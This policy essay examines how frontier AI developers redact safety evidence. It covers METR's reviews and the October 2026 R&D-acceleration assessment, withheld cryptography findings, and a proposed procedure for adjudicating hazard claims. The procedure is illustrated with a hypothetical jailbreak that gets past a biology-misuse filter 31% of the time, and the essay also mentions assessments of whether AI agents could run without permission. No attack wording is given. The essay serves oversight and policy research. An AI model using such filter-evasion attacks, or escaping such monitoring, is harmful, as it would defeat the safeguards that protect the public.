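METR's next project was more ambitious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The process had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
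2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The last stage was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had made METR submit some of its reports for approval. But the third stage left the companies in control of the evidence. They could redact any non-public information about themselves or have METR anonymise it, so a reader might learn that one of the four had a problem without learning which. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Bad press can push companies to improve, as it seems to have done with toxic emissions, so hiding which company has a problem removes one of the main benefits of disclosure.

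METR published a redaction summary statement instead of an itemised list of redactions. The statement said that, except where the report noted otherwise, METR had seen no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. METR called its judgement of what was important subjective. It also acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked those gaps. Readers therefore know that the missing material doesn't change METR's conclusions, but not how much is missing.

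Under the strangest term, a company could leave the project for any reason, even after reading METR's private report, and METR would not tell the public. This right lasted until the company approved the release of any of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and then left, or what the four would have done if METR's private reports had been more damaging.

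There is a decent defence of this arrangement for a pilot. The companies had no duty to take part, nobody had run such an exercise before, and a public exit might have frightened them off altogether. Access to four competitors' internal information, even on bad terms, was probably worth more to the public than no access. But the defence gets weaker each time someone repeats the exercise. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026 and wanted clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

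METR also wrote that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected the project's design and its decisions along the way, including a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, which is ordinary caution. The high bar is more worrying, because a reviewer who didn't need the companies' goodwill might have rejected some of the redactions METR let pass. Judges have that independence, since a judge who rules against the CIA can still hear later CIA cases.

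### When the best evidence goes

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees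 received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

This arrangement soon had a serious test when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company's safety work may fall behind if its AI improves itself quickly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

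METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That table is the closest thing to a Vaughn index that an AI developer's redactions have produced, although METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

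Anthropic's stated reason was that the passages held confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers." This could be a trade secret claim, since a rival that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research would save money. It could also be a hazard claim, if faster progress everywhere is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive had argued that September. To judge a trade secret claim, an adjudicator would look at whether rivals already know the methods. To support a hazard claim, the company would have to show that the particular passage would speed rivals up enough to matter to public safety. METR had the knowledge to test either claim, but its agreement didn't let it reject them.

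The new access exposed one gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

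The public sentence wasn't false, but no redaction mark showed that a doubt had been removed, so only someone with both versions could have noticed. METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

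### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a much larger secrecy claim in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They announced that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the flaws, which are in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

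The government's warnings three days earlier had been confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes a statement in which three federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, and a separate notice the same day in which the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both could be true, but Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government coordinating to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

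*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This check is valuable because it rules out the possibility that two AI companies were exaggerating what their models could do. But the confirmation covers only the finding, and no one outside government has tested whether each withheld detail needs to be secret. The centre is also part of GCHQ, an intelligence service that breaks codes, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether a weakness in a code should stay unpublished.

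The details don't all deserve the same protection.

The case for hiding the methods is strong because anyone who had them could start building attacks, and defenders can switch to the new standards without them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may soon do the same, but secrecy still gives defenders time to switch. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the government is urging everyone else to hurry.

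Whether to name the affected algorithms is a harder case. An engineer who can't replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove who authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief points out that the companies haven't disclosed whether the flaws affect it. But a name would show an attacker with a capable model where to look. Officials and companies have already listed what is safe, which helps defenders but also narrows an attacker's search. The post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

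The case for hiding the dates is the weakest. A rival might learn something from them about how capable the unreleased models are, but they would help a codebreaker very little. Publishing them would also let the public check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could at least have given the month. They also set no date for publishing the rest, unlike the software researchers who give a manufacturer 90 days before publishing.

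### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has also agreed with six companies on a deadline for them to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding" and notes that federal legislation could follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the terms include an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

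On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will also have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no penalty for missing a date.

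The published list of commitments also does not cover what the auditors may read or publish, or whether they may comment on redactions. Those terms will presumably depend on the contract each company signs. An auditor could get far more access than METR has had, or could receive a prepared file and write a letter that only the board sees.

The table compares these arrangements by three things that a court or a regulator would usually have.

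| Arrangement | Independence | Power to compel documents | Power to overrule a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | Outside non-profit, invited by the company | None | None, though Anthropic added a summary at its request in 2025 |
| Frontier Risk Report | The same, and it wanted to keep four companies' goodwill | None, and a company could leave silently | None; METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
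| METR inside Anthropic | Unpaid, but using the company's models and offices | None, though its access was wide | None; METR could disclose that redactions had happened |
| Cryptography findings | Government agencies with their own reasons for secrecy | None that either company has disclosed | Officials advised on disclosure, but no one has publicly contested it |
| Accord auditors | Each company hires its own | None in the published commitments | None in the published commitments |

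The independence of the Accord's auditors will depend on who pays them and who can dismiss them. Anthropic has written that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, which is a sensible minimum. The published commitments don't require this of the other five companies.

Anthropic regards its agreement with METR as part of keeping its promise under the accord, so the other companies may copy it. An auditor would then at least be able to reveal that a company had removed most of the best evidence. If they instead copy the terms Anthropic was using a few months earlier, a company could veto an audit it disliked, and the public might never learn what the auditor had found.

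## A procedure for judging AI hazard claims

In August 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied without releasing them. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company's assurance about its safeguards was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while it withheld the logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a plan to work with METR on an independent review. The review may well settle the facts, but no official was responsible for reading the logs and deciding which parts, if any, had to stay secret.

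Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to a full procedure, proposing that a committee rule on each decision to withhold part of a safety study. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, send sensitive evidence to a confidential panel before it publishes a paper claiming that an advanced model is safe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's access and decide for themselves what to publish. Hattingh's challenge procedure covers trade secrets.

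Each proposal is incomplete. Navaie's committee includes the study's lead researcher, so the claimant helps judge its own claim. A conference can only reject a paper, and embedded evaluators work on whatever terms the company accepts. A legislature could combine the best parts of these proposals with what courts and regulators already do. The procedure would have nine steps: an itemised claim, a check for what is already public, a harm test, private inspection, partial release, a public-interest test, an expiry date, published reasons and an appeal.

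### Four redactions, one label

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report on a new chatbot and concludes that its safeguards make biological misuse very unlikely. The report has four redactions, all labelled "public safety":

- the wording of an attack that still gets past the filter on dangerous biology questions;
- how often the attack works, which is 62 times in 200 tries, or 31%;
- the computing power the developer spent looking for attacks, which is 40,000 hours of work by a single AI chip;
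- the model's score on a test of laboratory problem-solving, which is 71%, against an average of 45% for the biologists who took it.

Developers publish safety reports without anyone requesting them, so no obvious event starts a dispute. The developer would therefore file the full text with the adjudicator, or keep it ready for inspection, on the day it publishes the redacted version. The adjudicator would check a random sample of reports, and anyone could ask it to review a particular redaction. US law on hazardous chemicals already lets members of the public petition for such a review, as Hattingh notes.

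The developer then has to make a separate claim for each redaction. Separate claims matter more for AI reports than for most government files, because one page can mix a trade secret, a weakness in the company's defences and a dangerous method. Navaie's form has five questions: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad that would be, whether editing or restricted access would reduce the danger, how widely to release it, and when to look at it again. A blank answer is a reason to refuse the redaction.

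The form should also record what the public can already find out, which Navaie's form leaves out. It should also identify which of the developer's safety conclusions depends on the passage. That idea comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want authors to list each safety claim with the evidence someone would need to check it.

When the developer in the example fills in the form, it has to drop the safety label from the number 40,000 and claim a trade secret instead, because nobody could use that number to hurt the public. It also struggles to explain who would misuse the 71% score, or how. Its safety claims about the attack and the attack's success rate are more serious, since both concern a vulnerability it has not yet fixed.

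### What an attacker could already find

The adjudicator next checks what is already public. Companies have little reason to check this themselves. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most companies claim trade secrecy even for information that might not qualify.

For AI claims, the reviewers would also give the public material to another model and see whether it can derive the secret. They should run that model on their own computers, since typing hints about the secret into a rival's chatbot would reveal them to the rival.

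In the example, the reviewers find the general idea behind the attack in published research. They give that research to a downloadable model and to three security testers, who have two days to build a working version. The best attempt succeeds 3% of the time. The developer's version succeeds ten times as often, so withholding it does deprive attackers of a more effective attack.

The other claims are weaker. Two rivals have published their testing budgets, which suggests that the industry doesn't guard such figures very closely, though nobody outside this company knows its budget. A competitor's model has a published score of 68% on the same biology test.

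### Putting numbers on the danger

The developer estimates the added harm, meaning the increase in the chance of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose 50 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon from this chatbot. Five of them would discover the attack on their own, and 30 would use it if the developer published it. One in 100,000 of the people who get past the filter causes an outbreak that kills 1,000 people.

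> Without publication: 5 × 1/100,000 = a 0.005% chance of an outbreak each year
>
> With publication: 30 × 1/100,000 = a 0.03% chance
>
> Added harm: 0.025% × 1,000 deaths = 0.25 deaths a year

An adjudicator who asked only whether harm was likely would probably release the attack, because even after publication the chance of harm would be only 0.03% a year.

The weak point is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred. The adjudicator should ask whether the ruling would change if the figure were a hundred times higher or lower. The higher figure would mean 25 added deaths a year, and the lower would mean one every 400 years. The ruling on the attack stays the same across that range, because ordinary readers gain almost nothing from the attack's exact wording. If a ruling would change within the range, the adjudicator should admit that it is a guess and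 set an early date to review it.

Publishing the success rate without the attack would add far less harm. It might encourage somebody to keep trying, so that 5.5 people a year got through instead of five, which would add 0.005 deaths a year. But publicity could also lead the developer to fix the flaw sooner. If the fix would otherwise take 90 days, finishing it about eight days sooner would cancel out the added harm. If disclosure sped up the fix by more than that, it might make people slightly safer.

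Publishing the biology score adds almost no risk, because someone who chose this chatbot for its 71% would otherwise have chosen the one that scored 68%. The computing figure endangers nobody, so the developer has to show that publishing it would damage its business. The developer says a competitor could use the figure to work out how cheaply it tests its models. This is plausible, but it is only a reason to hide the exact number, and the developer could still publish the rough size.

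### Trying the attack

Reviewers of an AI hazard claim can often test the alleged attack, unlike a judge who reads a flood map in private and can't test what a saboteur would do with it. To run the test, they need more than the redacted page. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out graded levels of access to a developer's safeguards, from a list of them to the filter's thresholds and training data. It suggests showing the most sensitive material under monitored conditions for a limited time. Checking the attack would require close to the fullest level of access, but only for a few days.

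Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a panel of five to seven people review anything involving weapons, cyberattacks or deception, and that a single expert review other material. A single expert makes sense for the computing figure. Seven readers seem too many for one dangerous paragraph, and two or three well-chosen ones would probably judge it just as well.

Here a security tester and a microbiologist visit the developer's office and run the attack another 200 times. They get nearly the same success rate, but they notice that 31% understates the problem because an attacker can try again. If each try is independent, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once about 84% of the time.

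They also find that the redaction over the biology score covers a table of scores for each type of pathogen, which the developer didn't mention in its claim. The microbiologist thinks this table is sensitive, since it would show an attacker which types the model scores highest on.

### Who gets which part

Most of the four redactions don't need an all-or-nothing ruling. Navaie describes four levels of release: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed publication. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) went further and suggested giving audiences different levels of detail according to their security clearance or legal duties. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar split for information about how companies govern their own use of AI, with summaries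 for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

Telling other developers matters more for AI than for most secrets, because their filters may have the same weakness. There are few enough of them to tell privately, unlike the laboratories that needed the flu data. The adjudicator would therefore keep the attack from the public but have the developer send it to its competitors' security teams, who would be obliged to use it only for repairs.

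Several organisations have already worked out what is safe to publish about the biology test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that public reports name the field, describe the kind of test and include one sample question, but omit hazardous details such as the name of the virus. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests that covers what they measure, how the testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. Publishing a total score is consistent with both documents.

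SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, withholds dangerous material and protected intellectual property. It decides what is dangerous partly by consulting academics, civil society and governments. It does not let developers redact its results to hide an unfavourable finding. An adjudicator should adopt the same rule, because a high score on a weapons-related test is both the result that sounds most dangerous and the one a company would most like to hide.

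The adjudicator then weighs the remaining harm against what the public would gain. Safety reports exist to support a conclusion, so the adjudicator can ask whether a reader could judge the developer's conclusion without the passage. METR asks something similar when it considers whether a redaction is material.

The developer concluded that biological misuse is very unlikely. Readers can't assess that conclusion without the success rate, and they need the biology score to know how much the filter is holding back. They also need some idea of the computing power, because finding only one attack after 40,000 hours of searching is more reassuring than finding one after 40. The public interest in disclosing the rough amount of computing power therefore outweighs the trade secret, and Hattingh's proposed exception would give the same result. Readers would learn almost nothing more about the risk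 from the wording of the attack.

The published report would now include something like this:

> One attack still gets past our biology filter. It worked in 62 of 200 tries, and we estimate that someone who tried five times would get through about 84% of the time. We searched for between 10,000 and 100,000 chip-hours and found no other attack. The model scored 71% on a test of laboratory problem-solving, where biologists averaged 45%.

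This would make many readers doubt that misuse is "very unlikely". The developer could reply that getting past the filter is only one of many steps to a weapon, and readers could judge that argument too.

### Dates, reasons and appeals

The adjudicator would release the wording of the attack a month after the developer repaired the filter, unless other companies still had the same weakness. Safeguards can change quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports "staggering changes" in how models performed during the three months spent finishing the work. A secrecy ruling based on how a filter behaved in January could be out of date by April, so the adjudicator should review the ruling every 90 days.

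Software researchers publish vulnerabilities at a fixed deadline, but that would be reckless for an attack that lets people get weapons advice from a model. Instead, after 90 days, the developer would have to state in its report that the vulnerability is still open, and keep the statement there until it is fixed. This milder penalty would keep most of the pressure on the developer to fix it.

Keeping one attack secret achieves little if people can download the model, because anyone with a copy can usually remove the safeguards altogether. The case for secrecy is strongest for models that run only on the company's own computers.

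The exact computing figure can be published after two years, when the company's testing methods will probably have changed. The table of scores by pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way, so it gets a yearly review instead of an automatic release.

The adjudicator then publishes its reasons. Navaie would put every restriction in a public log, with the type of material withheld, the date of the next review and the names of the committee members who signed. Vishwarupe and colleagues would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the hidden evidence supports the claim, signed by role rather than by name. Signing by name encourages care, but it also reveals to a thief or a foreign intelligence service whom to approach. The official who makes the ruling should sign it by name, but the microbiologist who has read the details of the attack should probably stay anonymous.

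Either side could appeal, including whoever challenged the redaction. Navaie proposes sending a disputed restriction to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. Replacing all the members would be better, since people are usually reluctant to overrule themselves, but a small country may have too few experts to replace more than half.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes two useful rules for appeals in a different kind of audit, which tests whether research staff understand the work AI has done for them. The appeal board relies mainly on the original audit meeting, so that the audited team doesn't get extra time to prepare. Any limits the auditors imposed stay in force during the appeal.

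Applied to secrecy, the first rule would stop a developer from saving its best arguments for the appeal, but it would need an exception for new evidence of serious danger. The second rule needs adapting. The redacted passage has to stay secret until the appeal is over, but that gives the developer a reason to appeal everything.

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way around this. Authors who can't show their evidence even to a confidential panel may mention the claim as background, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. A regulator could treat disputed evidence the same way. While an appeal over the success rate continues, the developer would have to mark its conclusion about misuse as unverified. Delay would then disadvantage the developer without revealing the secret.

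| Redaction | Ruling | Main reason | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the attack | Withhold from the public, share with other developers | It would help attackers, and readers can judge the risk without it | A month after the repair, with a review every 90 days |
| Success rate | Publish, along with the five-try estimate | The developer's conclusion depends on it | None |
| Computing power | Publish a range | Readers need the rough size, and only the exact figure could interest a rival | Exact figure after two years |
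| Biology score | Publish the total, withhold the table by pathogen | Similar totals are already public, but the table could guide an attacker | Yearly review of the table |

### Who should decide

The same four redactions could go to a court, an information commissioner, an AI regulator or an accredited auditor.

| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Little of its own, though it can appoint experts | Strongest, since judges depend on neither developers nor ministers | Months or years | Low if the judge reads alone, higher with lawyers and clerks |
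| Information commissioner | Good on secrecy law, weak on biology and AI | Strong | Often months | Moderate, because its staff rarely handle weapons material |
| AI regulator | Best, if it can pay enough to hire people | Mixed, because governments may want to protect their own industry or their own secrets | Weeks, with enough staff | High if it stores every report, low if it reads them on site |
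| Accredited auditor | Strong on AI, varies on weapons | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Fastest, since it may already be inside | Low for documents, but its staff may later work for rivals |

A regulator should probably make the first ruling, using auditors to inspect and test, and a court should hear appeals on points of law. The court is the slowest of these bodies, so it should get the fewest cases. An information commissioner's main advantage is long practice at making public bodies explain themselves, and the regulator could borrow the commissioner's staff or at least its forms.

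The regulator should also choose the auditor. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the conference assign each paper to a reviewing body by subject, because authors would otherwise pick the most lenient one. Developers could pay into a common fund, so that no auditor's income depends on one company's goodwill.

Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and they would prefer evaluators to be present at AI companies continuously. Because people who spend years inside a company tend to adopt its point of view, the researchers also suggest having colleagues from outside review the evaluators' findings.

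American states are still far from this. An earlier version of California's law would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This arrangement has the weakness shown in the table, because the developer hires the auditor, but it is the most obvious place to add a review of redactions.

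### Can it keep up with the models?

Civio took seven years to win its case over BOSCO, and an AI company may replace a model within months. Even a ruling that took six months could come after people had stopped using the model.

Deadlines help, but regulators miss them. Reusing rulings helps more, because the same question usually comes up again with later models. The developer will run the same biology test on its next chatbot, so a ruling that total scores are publishable settles the matter for later reports and for other companies. Each new report should then raise fewer questions. If the regulator is late, the developer's report should carry a note that nobody has checked the redaction. This is better than releasing the redacted text automatically, which would punish the company for the regulator's delay.

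The workload looks small. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper. At that rate, a hundred reports a year would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or about three or four people working full time. The estimate is untested, and a hard hazard claim that needs volunteers and experiments would take much longer. But even if the work took ten times as many hours, a small office could do it.

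### A better target for thieves

Every reviewer who reads a dangerous method is another person a thief could rob, bribe or threaten. A regulator that collected the whole industry's unredacted reports would be a greater risk, because one break-in would expose them all.

The remedy is for reviewers to examine the secret material where it is kept. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a "clean room", a locked-down computer system in which the reviewer can read a document but can't copy text, take screenshots or plug in a drive. The system records everything the reviewer does. For the most sensitive material, the reviewer would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The adjudicator could leave its notes in that room.

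This protects the document, but reviewers can still remember the attack. So can the company's own staff. If 200 employees have access to the attack, three reviewers raise the number of people who know it by 1.5%, which changes the risk very little unless the reviewers are much less trustworthy than the average employee. If only four people at the company know a secret, adding three is a serious increase, and the adjudicator should settle for one reviewer.

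Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company has shared an unredacted report with an evaluator, the report may become subject to compelled disclosure, for example in a lawsuit. A statute that creates reviewers should therefore exempt what they read from public-records requests and direct courts to seek it from the developer first.

### Reports that nobody writes

The most worrying objection is that review would discourage candour. A developer might leave more out of its reports and tell its staff to discuss problems by phone. Outside evaluators may already have this effect. Charnock and colleagues list the danger that employees will censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Similarly, the reviewers who published a critique of one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments wrote in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety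 Case* (2026) that publishing criticism could discourage companies from sharing such arguments at all.

The law can partly address this by specifying what details developers must write down. If it requires a success rate for every known attack, for example, leaving the rate out is a breach. Reviewers should also be able to interview staff, who may remember what nobody recorded. A developer that has no written evidence for a safety conclusion should have to mark the conclusion as unverified, just as if it had refused to show the evidence, so that writing less would make the company look less safe.

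Some participants at the workshop on risk modelling wanted a legal safe harbour for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it. They thought that without one, companies would have strong reasons to suppress the information. A narrow safe harbour makes sense, because nobody should be able to sue a developer merely for telling the regulator about an attack. But it should not cover neglect, or a company that had ignored a vulnerability for a year could escape responsibility by reporting it.

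This would probably affect ordinary cases, where a manager is deciding how much detail is worth the trouble of writing down. A determined company could still keep its worst findings out of writing.

### Finding people without ties

Most people who understand advanced AI models have worked for the companies that make them, received funding from them or written papers with their staff. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar a reviewer who had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years, received money from the organisation in the past two, or held a significant stake in it. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to the industry would be impractical because the pool of experts is so small. They would rather require evaluators to declare their interests, rotate between companies and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed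 or one of its competitors.

The strict rules suit the adjudicator, who needs good judgement more than technical skill and could come from any field. Technical reviewers can follow the looser rules because the adjudicator can question their findings. For example, a security tester who once worked for the developer could still run the attack 200 times and count the successes, as long as someone else checks the count.

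The shortage is also less severe for hazard claims than for claims about AI itself, because most microbiologists and chemists have never worked for an AI company. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of cryptographers. These experts' own fields may bias them in other ways, as when flu researchers wanted the flu papers published. A panel should therefore include someone from a neighbouring field who knows the techniques but doesn't depend on the same grants.
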